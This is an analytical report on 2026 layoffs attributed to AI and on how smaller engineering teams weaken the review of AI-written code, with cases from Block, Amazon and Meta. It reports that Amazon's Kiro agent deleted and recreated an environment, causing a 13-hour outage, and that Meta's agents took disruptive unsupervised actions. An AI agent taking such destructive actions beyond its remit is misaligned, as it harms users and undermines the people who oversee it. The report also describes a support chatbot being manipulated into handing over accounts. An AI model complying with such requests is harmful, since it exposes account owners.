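The best-known layoff that a chief executive has attributed to AI is at Block, which owns the payment services Square and Cash App. On February 26, 2026, the company announced that it would cut more than 4,000 of its roughly 10,000 jobs. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, told shareholders that a much smaller team using the company's AI tools could "do more and do it better". The shares rose 22% in after-hours trading, according to Reuters' *Jack Dorsey's Block to cut over 4,000 jobs as AI use expands* (2026). Payment Expert's *Block cuts 4000 jobs amid growth* (2026) reports that Dorsey also predicted most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year.

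All three explanations fit Block to some extent. The company had invested heavily in AI and built its own tool, Goose. Its finance chief, Amrita Ahuja, told Fortune (2026), "I don't think this is about bloat." Block wasn't short of money either. Its gross profit had grown by 24% to $2.87 billion in the latest quarter, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

According to Hoque and colleagues, Dorsey presented Block's cut as a bet on where the technology was going, but also attributed some of the layoffs to overhiring during the pandemic. They treat it as the leading example of an anticipatory cut. Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey's Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026) notes that Block had been restructuring since 2024 because its shares had lagged. Less than three weeks before the announcement, *Dorsey's Block cutting up to 10% of staff in efficiency push* (Mascarenhas and Mason, 2026)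 had reported a smaller round of cuts. The best guess is that Block would have cut some jobs anyway, but AI made the cuts deeper and more sudden.

Gross profit per employee, Block's favorite measure, can't show whether AI caused the layoffs. It was $1 million in 2025, and the company's targets implied about $2 million for 2026. Cutting staff from 10,000 to 6,000 raises the figure to $1.67 million even if nothing else changes. If gross profit also grows by 20%, which is slower than Block was already growing, the figure reaches $2 million. Block could therefore double it without any employee becoming more productive, provided that the business kept growing after the cut.

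Block's business kept growing. In August, Dorsey said that the company was developing and shipping products faster than before (Adams, 2026, *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*). In the third quarter, gross profit rose 22% from a year earlier, and adjusted operating income nearly doubled to $923 million. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) attributes that increase almost entirely to Cash App's lending business, where new consumer loans grew by 40%. *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth* (Shaju and Srivastava, 2026) also credits steady consumer spending. A lender can do well for two quarters without proper code review, so these results don't show whether Block's code is getting it.

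Block's savings on software are smaller than one might expect from a cut of 40%. It spent $636 million on product development in the third quarter, 11% less than a year earlier, according to 商傳媒's *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026). Perhaps it cut engineers less than other staff, or spent some of the saved salaries on AI. The restructuring cost about $495 million. At about $79 million a quarter, the savings on product development alone would take more than six quarters to cover that, although Block saved money in other departments too. Nothing in its results so far suggests that the cut was a mistake, but the bad cut to the team of 20 would probably look just as good this early.

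Other companies have little reason to expect the 22% jump in share price that Block saw. The Financial Times found that fewer than half of AI-related layoff announcements over the past year lifted the company's shares the next day. Over the following 30 trading days, companies that cited AI trailed the Nasdaq index by almost 10%. Ma likewise found an average reaction close to zero. Many of the companies that cited AI were software companies whose shares had already fallen because investors feared competition from AI, so the layoffs may not explain why they trailed the index.

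### Microsoft

In July 2026, by contrast, Microsoft insisted that the roughly 4,800 jobs it was cutting while restructuring around AI were "not being replaced by AI" (Betz, 2026, *Microsoft cuts 4,800 positions, insists jobs 'not being replaced by AI'*). This could well be true, because in May Angelo had listed Microsoft among the companies that said they needed to cut staff to free up cash as they spent more on AI infrastructure.

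Microsoft's explanation deserves as much caution as Block's, because it also suits the company. Microsoft sells AI tools to employers whose staff may be afraid of them, so it would rather not link those tools to job losses. Block wanted investors to see it as a company that AI had made more efficient. The two companies might have explained the same cut differently even if they had made it for the same reason. A tracker using Lee's definition could also count Microsoft's 4,800 job cuts as AI layoffs if the press linked them to AI spending, despite the company's denial.

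## How do staff cuts weaken the checking of AI-written code?

Whatever reason a company gives for cutting engineers, those who stay have to check the code it goes on producing. A simple formula gives the average time they can spend on each change:

review minutes per change = reviewers × weekly review minutes each ÷ changes per week.

Suppose ten engineers each review for four hours a week, and the team produces 50 changes a week. Each change gets 10 × 240 ÷ 50 = 48 minutes of review. If AI tools double the number of changes, that falls to 24 minutes. If the company also cuts the team to six and still expects 100 changes a week, it falls to 14.4 minutes. To get back to 48 minutes, each of the six would have to review for about 13.3 hours a week, a third of a 40-hour week.

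The tools halve the time available to check each change, from 48 minutes to 24, and the staff cut then removes 40% of what is left, or 9.6 minutes. If the company had cut the team before buying the tools, the cut would have removed 19.2 minutes and the tools 14.4. Averaged over both orders, the tools account for 57% of the lost time and the cut for 43%.

Doubling is more than most studies have measured. Murphy-Hill and colleagues estimated that agents raised the number of merged changes at Microsoft by 24%. With that increase, ten engineers would have 39 minutes for each change and six would have 23. The staff cut would then reduce the time for each change more than the tools would, whichever came first.

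The team could also take its time and let changes wait. If a proper review takes 30 minutes, ten engineers can do 80 a week and six can do 48. The queue of unreviewed changes then grows like this:

| | 50 changes a week | 100 changes a week |
|---|---|---|
| Ten reviewers | no growth | 20 a week |
| Six reviewers | 2 a week | 52 a week |

The cut alone adds 2 changes a week to the review queue and the tools alone add 20, but together they add 52. The original team could review 30 more changes a week than it needed to, enough to absorb most of the cut or much of the extra code, but not both. After ten weeks, 520 changes would be waiting, which would take six people almost 11 weeks to review. Few companies would accept such a backlog, so the engineers would probably start approving changes without reading them properly.

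The cut does this damage because the company still wants 100 changes a week from six people. If each of the six made ten changes a week, as each of the ten engineers did with the tools, the team would make 60, and each change would still get 24 minutes of review. So a company that accepts less code can lose engineers without rushing its reviews. But managers usually cut staff because they want fewer people to do the same work. The team that went from 20 engineers to 16 was supposed to write as much code as before, with a fifth fewer reviewers. If the company had kept all 20 and asked for no more code, the engineers could have used the time they saved on writing to review changes.

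### Do hurried reviews let more faults through?

Some of the most detailed evidence predates AI tools. McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014), in *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, studied four releases of three open-source projects: Qt, which programmers use to build applications, and VTK and ITK, which process images. They counted the faults that developers fixed in each component in the six months after a release. They checked whether components that were reviewed less before the release had more faults, allowing for differences such as size, earlier faults and the number of occasional contributors.

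Whether anybody had reviewed the changes only weakly predicted faults after release. Components with more reviewed changes had fewer faults in two of the four releases, but there was no clear link in the other two. In Qt 5.0, 18% of the components whose changes were all reviewed still had a fault after release, compared with 23% of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance.

McIntosh and colleagues therefore looked at how thorough the reviews were, using only components in which every change had been reviewed. They counted the changes approved only by their own author, those approved faster than 200 lines an hour, and those nobody had discussed. Components with more undiscussed changes had more faults in all three releases that had enough data. Haste and self-approval each made a clear difference in only one release.

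In Qt 5.0, their model predicts five faults in a typical component if authors alone approved at least 84% of its changes. Only about one component in 20 had that many. The prediction is a worst case because the calculation rounds any fraction of a fault up to a whole one. In Hua's sample of changes from 2026, 90% had no approval from anyone but the author, which is above the 84% threshold, though some of those developers may have been working alone.

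These results are correlations, and a part of the program that nobody cares about may get both careless code and careless reviews. But they fit the idea that a company can keep requiring approval for every change and still lose most of the benefit of review.

At the limit of 200 lines an hour, an engineer can read 160 lines in 48 minutes of review but only 48 lines in 14.4 minutes. A change of 10,000 lines, which is smaller than those pragdave regularly sees, would take 50 hours.

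### What has changed since the tools arrived?

AI tools can increase the amount of code that experienced engineers review even when nobody loses a job. In *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025) studied open-source projects that Microsoft owns. GitHub's June 2021 preview of Copilot officially supported only some programming languages, so they compared projects in those languages with projects in others.

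With the tool, the least active contributors saved 43.5% more edits and submitted 17.7% more changes. The core developers reviewed 6.5% more code and saved 19% fewer edits of their own. Submitted changes needed 2.4% more rework before the projects accepted them. These figures don't prove the claim in the paper's title that experienced developers became less productive, because an hour of review may be worth more than an hour of writing. They do suggest that a manager who ranked engineers by how much code they wrote would have marked down those doing the most checking.

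The Copilot preview was primitive by current standards, and volunteers on open projects can ignore work that employees can't, as some projects have had to. Xu and colleagues mention that cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for security reports in January 2026 because AI-generated reports had overwhelmed its reviewers without leading to anything they could act on.

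For *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) surveyed 158 professional engineers who used AI coding assistants, first in October 2024 and then again six months later, when 95 of them responded. In the second survey, 82% of respondents said they spent less time writing code. Of six tasks, only reviewing took more time on average, and the increase was slight. But when Vella and Blincoe grouped the tasks, they found a clear shift in the balance of work from creating code to verifying it.

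The researchers had expected a larger increase in reviewing and testing. They may not have found it because engineers don't think of checking an AI's suggestions as "code review". The researchers propose calling this activity "supervisory engineering work", which consists of directing the AI (explaining what is wanted and trying again when the result is wrong), evaluating its output, and correcting it. Much of this happens while the engineer is still writing the change, before a colleague sees it.

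If Vella and Blincoe are right, engineers do more checking than the hours they record as review, so a company that based its staff cuts on those hours would cut too deeply. The strain on engineers may also be hard to see. Both times they were surveyed, 84% of respondents said the tools made them more productive, but the share who said the tools had worsened their concentration, mental effort or feedback rose from 14% to 27%.

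The study is limited because it relies on participants' own reports of how they spent their time, 41% of the first group lived in New Zealand, and engineers who had given up on AI could not take part. It also ended before coding agents were widely used. Agents write more of the code on their own, so engineers probably evaluate it later and in larger pieces.

Surveys by DORA, Google's research program on software delivery, link AI use to more failures. *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025) drew on answers from nearly 5,000 technology professionals. In 2024, DORA found that teams using more AI delivered software more slowly. By 2025 they delivered faster, but their releases were still less stable, according to RedMonk (2025), a software industry analyst firm. Nathen Harvey of DORA was not surprised, telling TechTarget (2025) that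 there is always pressure to move faster, "and then stability kind of comes second."

The survey can't show that AI caused the instability, and TechTarget reports that 59% of respondents thought AI had improved their code's quality. Quality and instability could both have increased, since a team that writes better code on average can still have more failures if it releases much more of it.

In a model from DORA's 2026 report on the return on AI spending, 5% of changes cause a failure before a team adopts AI and 6% do afterwards, according to a personal blog post, *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026). At those rates, a team that went from 50 changes a week to 62 would go from 2.5 failures a week to 3.7, an increase of about 50%, even though the failure rate rose by only one percentage point.

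The same post gives much more dramatic numbers, which are less trustworthy. It says incidents per change rose by 242% while incidents per month rose by nearly 60%. If both figures described the same teams, the number of changes would have fallen by more than half, but the post also says teams were getting more done.

Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) reports more code but lower quality at every stage after writing, with the gap widening as firms use more AI. DeBellis and colleagues call AI an amplifier that helps well-run organizations and worsens the problems of badly run ones. Faros disputes the first part of that claim and doubts that good engineering practices protect a team. Faros sells software for tracking engineering work, so it has an interest in convincing companies that they need better measurements. Its report is therefore weaker evidence than an independent study with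 the same findings would be.

All these studies look at the effects of adopting AI, not of losing engineers. They add to the evidence that teams need their reviewers, but the effect of staff cuts on AI-assisted teams is still mostly inferred from the arithmetic and from older research.

### What leaves with the people?

The formula for review time treats all reviewers as equal. McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues found in a later version of their work, *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Modern Code Review Practices* (2015), that software quality also depends on how well reviewers know the part of the code they review.

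A cut can reduce this knowledge by a larger proportion than it reduces the staff. A company might have ten engineers and a product with ten parts, with exactly two engineers who understand each part, so that one can write a change and the other can check it. If the company dismisses four engineers at random, each part has a one in three chance (6/10 × 5/9) of keeping both of its experts, a 53% chance of keeping only one, and a 13% chance of losing both. The company keeps 60% of its engineers, but on average only about three of the ten parts still have both an informed author and an informed reviewer.

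Managers could better choose whom to lay off if they knew which engineers understood which parts of the code. But an organization chart doesn't contain that information, and managers don't choose who resigns.

In the best-known study of departures, Audris Mockus (2010) examined one large software project. Aranda (2011) summarizes the results in *Organizational Volatility and Its Effects on Software*. Customers were more likely to report faults in code if people had recently left the organization. Newcomers didn't seem to add faults, perhaps because they got simple tasks at first. Code complexity mattered more than any change in staff, but measures of organizational change still explained over 20% of the variation in how fault-prone the code was.

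The project was telephone switching software at Avaya, which was then laying people off and experimenting with outsourcing. Donadelli, Zhu and Rigby (2015), in *Organizational Volatility and Post-release Defects*, repeated the analysis on Google's Chrome browser, whose team was growing quickly, and got the opposite result. After they adjusted for how many people shared responsibility for the code, the parts that more developers had left had fewer faults.

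Donadelli and colleagues had not expected this. The difference may be that a growing team can replace people who leave and give them time to hand over their work, while a shrinking one can't. If so, Avaya is the better guide to what happens after a layoff. But the two projects may differ in many other ways, and two are too few to settle the question. Both studies also measured faults in general, so they can't separate the effect of losing a reviewer from that of losing an author.

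Companies can try to preserve what engineers know before they leave. For *Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss in Practice*, Robillard interviewed 27 developers and managers at three companies and concluded that the well-known remedies work only if a company adapts them to its own situation. AI may help, since some of Vella and Blincoe's respondents said it was good at explaining old code. It can explain what the code does, but it can't find the rule that the warehouse never checks an address twice if that rule exists only in an engineer's memory.

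### Can people keep paying attention?

Even a reviewer with enough time and knowledge may miss a fault, much as Doctorow's airport screeners miss guns. Psychologists also describe automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestions without checking carefully enough for errors.

Vella and Blincoe describe earlier research on people who supervise machines. Endsley and Kiris found that operators were slower to take over when a decision aid failed, and thought this was because the operators had gone from working on the problem to watching a solution they hadn't produced. The operators didn't report a lighter workload. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, whose paper "Ironies of Automation" (1983) dealt mainly with industrial plants, called the job of monitoring a machine "very boring but very responsible".

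Software engineers may do better than plant operators. Vella and Blincoe point out that directing an AI, questioning its output and fixing it is active work, unlike watching a dial. This objection is reasonable for an engineer who works alongside an assistant, but it applies less to someone who receives a finished change from an agent, and least of all to someone with 14 minutes to approve it.

Inattention doesn't necessarily mean more failures, because the tools may make fewer mistakes. The number of faults that get through in a week is

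changes × share with a fault × share of those faults that reviewers miss.

Suppose people write 50 changes, 10% have a fault, and reviewers miss 40% of the faults. Two faults get through. The team then switches to an AI that writes 100 changes, of which 4% have a fault. If the reviewers become less alert and miss 70% of the faults, 2.8 get through, even though each change is less than half as likely to have one. The reviewers would have to catch half of the faults to keep the number at two. If the AI's fault rate fell to 2%, 1.4 would get through, even if reviewers still missed 70%.

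So a sufficiently good tool can make up for worse checking. The danger is that a manager can't easily tell whether it has, because reviewers would raise few objections whether the code had few faults or they had stopped finding them.

When a fault gets through, the company's records will show who approved the change. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, in a system that combines people and machines, the nearest human can take the blame and protect the system's reputation, even if that person had little control over what happened.

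The engineer in the example who approves a faulty change after 14 minutes has made a mistake, but didn't decide how many changes there would be or how many colleagues would share the reviewing. If the company investigates only the approval, it may discipline or replace the engineer without reducing the workload, and the next reviewer will be just as rushed. Holding reviewers responsible can make them more careful, but only if they have the time to read a change and the authority to refuse it.

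### Where will the next reviewers come from?

Bainbridge also saw that automation would, over time, deprive people of the practice they need to take over when it fails, which is when the work is hardest. The first people to supervise an automated plant had learned the job by running the plant by hand, but their successors would not have that experience.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether something similar happens when programmers learn with AI. They did the research at Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools and had no obvious interest in finding that such tools harm learning. They recruited 52 people who programmed in Python at least weekly, over half of whom had been coding for seven years or more. None had used Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once.

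Everyone had up to 35 minutes to solve two problems with Trio. A randomly chosen half could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which could write the complete solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on the skills a reviewer needs: understanding Trio's concepts, reading code that used it, and finding errors in that code.

The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a difference of about 15 percentage points, though the paper gives it as 17%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. People without AI had run into more errors during the exercise and had to fix them themselves, which probably taught them how. The AI group wasn't clearly faster, but everyone in it finished both problems, while four people in the other group ran out of time.

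Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the AI users by what they had asked for:

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find or check for errors again and again | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
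| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the AI, so the most curious or capable ones may have asked better questions. But the pattern suggests that using AI doesn't have to prevent learning. The people who learned the most took only 2.5 to 4.5 minutes longer than those who handed everything to the AI. A team of six under pressure to do the work of ten might well decide to save those minutes.

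The trial covers at most 35 minutes of learning one new tool, with a quiz straight afterwards, so it can't show whether experienced engineers forget what they already know. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to do more harm than the chat assistant used in the trial, because people don't have to think about what to ask, but they didn't test this.

Other trials have found the opposite. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) found that students who could use AI while studying did better on a test without it. One study session without AI raised scores by about one standard deviation, and access to AI added roughly another quarter of a standard deviation. A smaller gain remained a week later. Students with AI were more likely to break the rules of the first test, which may explain some of the difference.

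*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of such trials, helps reconcile the results. In the trial with students, those who asked the AI to explain concepts gained the most, and those who had it write text lost their advantage when they could no longer use it. The review also describes experiments with 1,222 people in which AI help worsened later unaided work, mainly among those who had asked for solutions rather than hints. In most of these studies people chose how to use the AI, so it is hard to tell whether the differences came from how they used it or from how able they already were.

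Studies outside the classroom face the same difficulty. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose activity suggested that AI was replacing their practice improved more slowly, except those on teams for the top student contests. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked AI for help with logic puzzles later solved 11% fewer per minute without it than people who had not asked. But those who asked may have been worse at the puzzles to begin with.

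The supply of reviewers also depends on hiring, and firms that adopted coding tools seem to have hired fewer juniors. Suppose a company has ten experienced reviewers, loses one a year, and needs five years to train a junior as a replacement. If it stops hiring juniors today, it still has ten reviewers after five years, because the juniors it already employs replace those who leave. After ten years it has five. If it instead cuts junior hiring by 40%, as Raymond and Dillon estimated for junior software engineers, it has eight after ten years.

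The manager who stopped the hiring will probably have moved on before anybody notices. The company could hire experienced people from elsewhere, unless its competitors have also stopped training them. But AI has improved so quickly that nobody knows how many human reviewers a company will need in ten years. Training too many would waste some money, but a company that trains too few can't quickly get more.

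The juniors who do get hired also need more supervision. One of Vella and Blincoe's respondents said that junior colleagues using AI unsupervised sometimes got much further than before with unsuitable solutions to the wrong problem. An experienced engineer has to notice this and explain what went wrong, which takes time from the same four hours a week.

### A team of one

The strongest case for small teams comes from Itaú Unibanco, a large Brazilian bank, where one engineer with AI agents did a project planned for four people. *One Developer Is All You Need* describes how the engineer built a digital signature system in August and September 2025. The work took nine weeks instead of the planned 18. Staff costs fell from a planned 492,000 reais to 60,000, plus 5,000 to 7,000 for the AI tools. After the system passed its tests, only one fault was found, and that was before release.

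This is evidence that a company can cut a team by three-quarters and still get good software, at least for a while. The software had to fit into a regulated bank's existing systems, which is harder than building from scratch. The models have also improved since, so the same engineer could probably do more today.

Agents wrote the routine parts on their own, but the engineer carefully reviewed everything the AI produced for the bank's business rules. About 10% of the AI's code needed structural changes after its first review. The most common cause of rework was old software whose behavior nobody had written down. Eight years of experience, four of them at the bank, enabled the engineer to judge whether the code was right. The paper concludes that the engineer's knowledge, rather than the AI, was the scarce resource.

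The one-person team also had outside help. Other people tested each feature before release, and a specialist checked that people with disabilities could use it. These checks found the one late fault, an accessibility problem. If the bank had concluded from the result that it needed only one person and dismissed those specialists too, customers might have found the fault instead.

The engineer is also one of the paper's authors, and no independent observer followed the work. A single nine-week project is little evidence of what happens when the person falls ill, leaves, or has to answer alarms every night for a year. The paper warns that one person had become a single point of failure. It says extra people remain valuable for systems whose failure would do great damage and for those a company has to run for a long time.

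For most projects, the paper suggests two engineers who check each other's work, with part-time help from someone who decides what the product should do. The bank didn't test that arrangement but could probably afford it. A second engineer at the same pay would have added 60,000 reais, and the project would still have cost nearly three-quarters less than its original budget.

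## What happened at companies that cut deeply?

Itaú Unibanco tried its one-person team on a single project and could have added people if the work had gone badly. Amazon, Meta and Twitter each removed thousands of people from systems that the public was using. Critics of the cuts point to the outages and security failures that followed at Amazon and Meta, while people who think technology companies employ too many engineers cite Twitter, which kept running. The order of events is fairly clear in all three cases, but the causes are unclear.

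### Amazon

Amazon cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026. Most of the October cuts fell on middle managers, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had written in June 2025 that efficiency gains from AI would let the company manage with fewer people. But in October he told investors that the cuts were about culture, because the company had grown too fast during the pandemic. A separate memo about the same layoffs mentioned the need to adapt to "transformative technology".

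In December, between the two rounds, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, let the company's coding agent, Kiro, change a tool that customers use to track their costs. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which caused a 13-hour interruption, according to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. A senior employee told the newspaper that AI errors had caused two recent outages, which were "small but entirely foreseeable", The Stack reports.

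Amazon blamed the December failure on user error. It said somebody had set the access controls wrongly, which could have happened with any tool or without one. The interruption affected one service in one of Amazon's 39 regions, and no customers contacted the company about it. Amazon said the claim that a second event had affected AWS was "entirely false". Both accounts of the December failure could be true, since an agent can make a destructive choice only if somebody has given it the necessary access. Amazon also made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, so it apparently thought a second person would help. Neither account connects the failure to the job cuts.

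Several Amazon engineers told the Financial Times that, because of the cuts, their units were dealing with more "Sev2s" each day, which are incidents that need a rapid response to prevent an outage. Amazon disputes that the cuts increased outages. The engineers would know how often they had to respond, but they could be wrong about the reason. If a team shrinks from ten people to six and still has 30 incidents a week, each person handles five instead of three. To them, it would feel as if incidents had risen by two-thirds, even though the total had not changed.

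### The March outages

On March 5, 2026, Amazon's shopping site and app failed for nearly six hours. Customers could not pay, see prices or open their account details. Amazon blamed an erroneous "software code deployment". Tech Trenches' *Green All the Way Down*, a newsletter article, puts the loss at 6.3 million orders. Roytburg reports that the outage was one of four serious incidents on the retail site in one week.

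Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge of the site's infrastructure, asked engineers to attend a weekly meeting that was normally optional. A briefing note for the meeting described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that each failure had spread widely, and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as one of the factors. The Financial Times, which saw both versions of the note, reported that somebody deleted the reference to AI before the meeting.

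Amazon disputes most of what reporters drew from these documents:

| | What the press reported | What Amazon replied |
|---|---|---|
| AI's part in the outages | AI-assisted changes were a factor in a series of incidents | One recent incident involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code |
| Approval of changes | Junior and mid-level engineers need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes | Amazon introduced no new approval requirement |
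| The meeting | A "deep dive" into what had gone wrong | A routine weekly review |

In its fullest reply, Amazon said that the outages were unrelated. In the one that involved AI, it said, an engineer had followed bad advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems had then let the mistake spread further than it should have. The company said it had fixed the problem and updated its guidance. It also said that AWS was not involved, and that other outlets had kept repeating claims that the Financial Times had corrected.

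Much of the disagreement may come from the two sides describing different things. Amazon was answering for a few outages in one week, while the trend in the briefing note went back to the third quarter of 2025, as Roytburg reports. "AI-assisted" is also a wider category than "AI-written", since it covers an engineer who asks a tool for advice and then writes the code by hand. So the note and Amazon's response could both be accurate. The deletion doesn't settle the matter, because an employee might have removed either an embarrassing truth or a guess that the investigation had not supported.

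The weakest part of Amazon's statement is its claim that the cause of the wiki incident was "unrelated to AI". Corey Quinn, who writes the newsletter Last Week in AWS, mocks the defense that the AI only passed on bad documentation and did not write bad code. The engineer would probably not have made the mistake without the tool's advice. The incident also shows why a company might miss experienced staff. An AI tool that relies on written records will repeat any outdated information in them, while someone who has worked on the system recently may know better. It is not publicly known whether such a person had left the team.

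Amazon also says it has seen no compelling evidence that incidents are more common with AI tools. The Register's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages* points out that the company has released no data that would let anyone check. According to The Register, James Gosling, the creator of the Java programming language, blames layoffs in teams that looked after critical infrastructure. This is an expert's opinion, formed without Amazon's incident records.

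The timing of the incidents is weak evidence that the cuts caused them. If the trend began in the third quarter of 2025, the October layoffs can't have started it, although they may have made it worse. The bad week in March could also have been chance. If the site averages one serious incident a week and incidents happen at random, about 2% of weeks would have four or more, but the chance of at least one such week in a year would be 63%.

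Even if the cuts caused the March 5 outage, they may still have saved money. Suppose each of the 30,000 employees cost $200,000 a year and each lost order was worth $50. The cuts would save $6 billion a year, and the outage would have lost $315 million in sales. Amazon would need about 19 such outages a year before the lost sales matched the savings. The lost profit would be smaller than the lost sales, because some customers probably ordered the next day and Amazon keeps only part of each sale. Losing human checking makes the cuts unprofitable only if the resulting failures cost more than the cuts save. A six-hour outage doesn't cost that much at a company of Amazon's size, though a theft of customer data might.

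### Did Amazon tighten its rules?

The approval rule was more widely reported than Amazon's denial. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* presented the rule as new, and Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* used it as an example of a company putting people back in charge. The rule would have been hard on senior engineers. If three of the ten reviewers in the earlier example were senior and had to approve all 50 changes a week, they would have about 14 minutes for each, as little as the team of six had after its cut.

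There is better evidence that Amazon temporarily tightened its controls on code changes. According to CNBC reporting cited by Roytburg, Treadwell wrote that Amazon would add "controlled friction" to changes affecting the most important parts of the shopping site. Tech Trenches describes a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 critical systems. If the reset began in March, it would have ended in June.

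By late October 2026, Amazon was telling engineers that not every task needs AI. Kobie (2026), in *Our most prolific engineers*, reports that the company wanted them to stop using it for its own sake as their token use surged. That advice might leave reviewers with less needless code to read, but it doesn't require anyone to check the results. The firmest change to review that Amazon has confirmed is still at AWS, which made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

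### Meta's plan

Meta's case is better documented. Katie Paul of Reuters revealed the company's plan in *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026). According to *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (Stan, 2026), Paul drew on scores of internal documents, posts and recordings, and on interviews with more than 20 people.

Meta's leaders drew up the plan, called Project Organization Transformation (OT), at a retreat in Hawaii in January 2026. AI agents would take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees, and small groups of people would oversee the agents. In planning exercises, executives considered shrinking many teams by as much as 60%. Some employees would move to other units and others would lose their jobs, in rounds in May and November. A human resources executive expected the layoffs to at least match the cuts of about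 25% that Meta had made three years earlier.

An internal guide described replacing product teams of 10 to 20 specialists with "pods" of three to five people, whose engineers and designers would share the title "builder" (Cornelißen, *220 Prozent mehr Code, 36 Prozent mehr Features*, 2026). In the pilot projects, a pod had two or three engineers and one designer (The News International, *Meta's secret plan to cut 60% of some teams with AI*, 2026). Executives had admired start-ups in Asia that worked similarly.

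Gergely Orosz, a former engineer who writes about the industry, thinks the companies that cut deeply copied the wrong thing. He argues in *The Pulse* that companies built around AI are small because they hired slowly, and that they never had a mass layoff to get there. He also thinks a healthy on-call rota needs at least six engineers, so that each is on duty no more than one week in six. With three engineers, each would be on duty every third week, or every second week if one resigned.

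At Meta, AI agents were causing problems before anyone lost a job. In March, infrastructure teams reported "reliability warning signs" as the amount of AI-written code grew. In April, an employee warned in an internal post that unsupervised agents were taking large-scale, disruptive actions that people would be unlikely to take. Cornelißen takes these dates from the Reuters investigation.

On the evening of May 19, Mark Zuckerberg called off planning for the November round of layoffs. Meta went ahead with the May round the next day and cut about 8,000 people, or 10% of its staff. It also dropped plans to fill 6,000 open positions, according to *Mark Zuckerberg's Meta bet that AI would shrink its management ranks* (Tronco, 2026).

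### Engineers who stayed on the payroll

Meta also moved about 7,000 employees into AI work, many of them to label data, which means preparing the examples an AI model learns from. Orosz reports that infrastructure and product teams lost 20% to 30% of their engineers to these moves, on top of roughly 10% to the layoffs. Orosz spoke to teams that had lost 30% to 40% of their people and were struggling with the work, some because the engineers who best understood their systems were gone.

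The loss may have been worse at Meta than it would be elsewhere. In *Why is Meta destroying its engineering organization?*, Orosz (2026) recalls that in 2022 the company had surprisingly little automated testing or documentation for its size. If that was still true in 2026, much of what engineers knew was not written down, and that knowledge became harder to reach once the engineers were labeling data in another division.

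A count of layoffs would leave out most of this, because the engineers who moved still worked for Meta. The company reported 75,472 employees at the end of June, only 3% fewer than three months before, because the total still included about 8,000 people affected by the layoffs. An investor could not have known from that figure that some teams had lost a third of their engineers.

The most embarrassing failure became public on June 1. Koebler (2026) reported in *Meta AI product marketed as "boosting support and safety"* that hackers had taken over well-known Instagram accounts, including a dormant Obama White House account, by asking Meta's support chatbot to change the accounts' email addresses. Automated tests and security scanners tend to miss this kind of fault.

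Unnamed Meta employees blamed deep cuts to security teams and AI-written code that only AI had reviewed, according to The Pixel Pioneers' *Slow down to speed up* (2026). They may well be right, but the report came only 12 days after the layoffs. If the faulty code was already live on May 20, the layoffs did not cause its release and could only have made it less likely that somebody would notice the fault in time.

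### More code, slightly more product

In early June, Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, posted internal figures comparing the company's output with a year earlier. Code changes to internal platforms and infrastructure had risen by 220%, while changes that reached users as new or better features had risen by 36%. Reuters learned from other internal posts that major technical and security incidents had increased by 40%, and the time staff spent fixing them by as much as 70%. Meta declined to comment on the incident figures.

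These figures help explain why the plan could look reasonable to an executive. A team that loses 60% of its people has to produce 2.5 times as much per person to keep up (1 ÷ 0.4). Code changes had risen to 3.2 times their old level, so by that measure the team could manage. But features had risen to only 1.36 times their old level. If the number of staff had stayed about the same over the year, that increase would justify a cut of no more than 26% (1 − 1/1.36), even before counting the extra time people were spending on incidents.

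Incidents rose to 1.4 times their old level while code changes rose to 3.2 times, so each change was about 56% less likely to lead to a major incident, though many of the changes may have been trivial. Incidents per feature rose by only about 3%. The average incident took up to 21% more staff time to fix (1.7 ÷ 1.4 = 1.21). This could be because engineers were repairing code they had not written, or because agents caused bigger failures than people used to.

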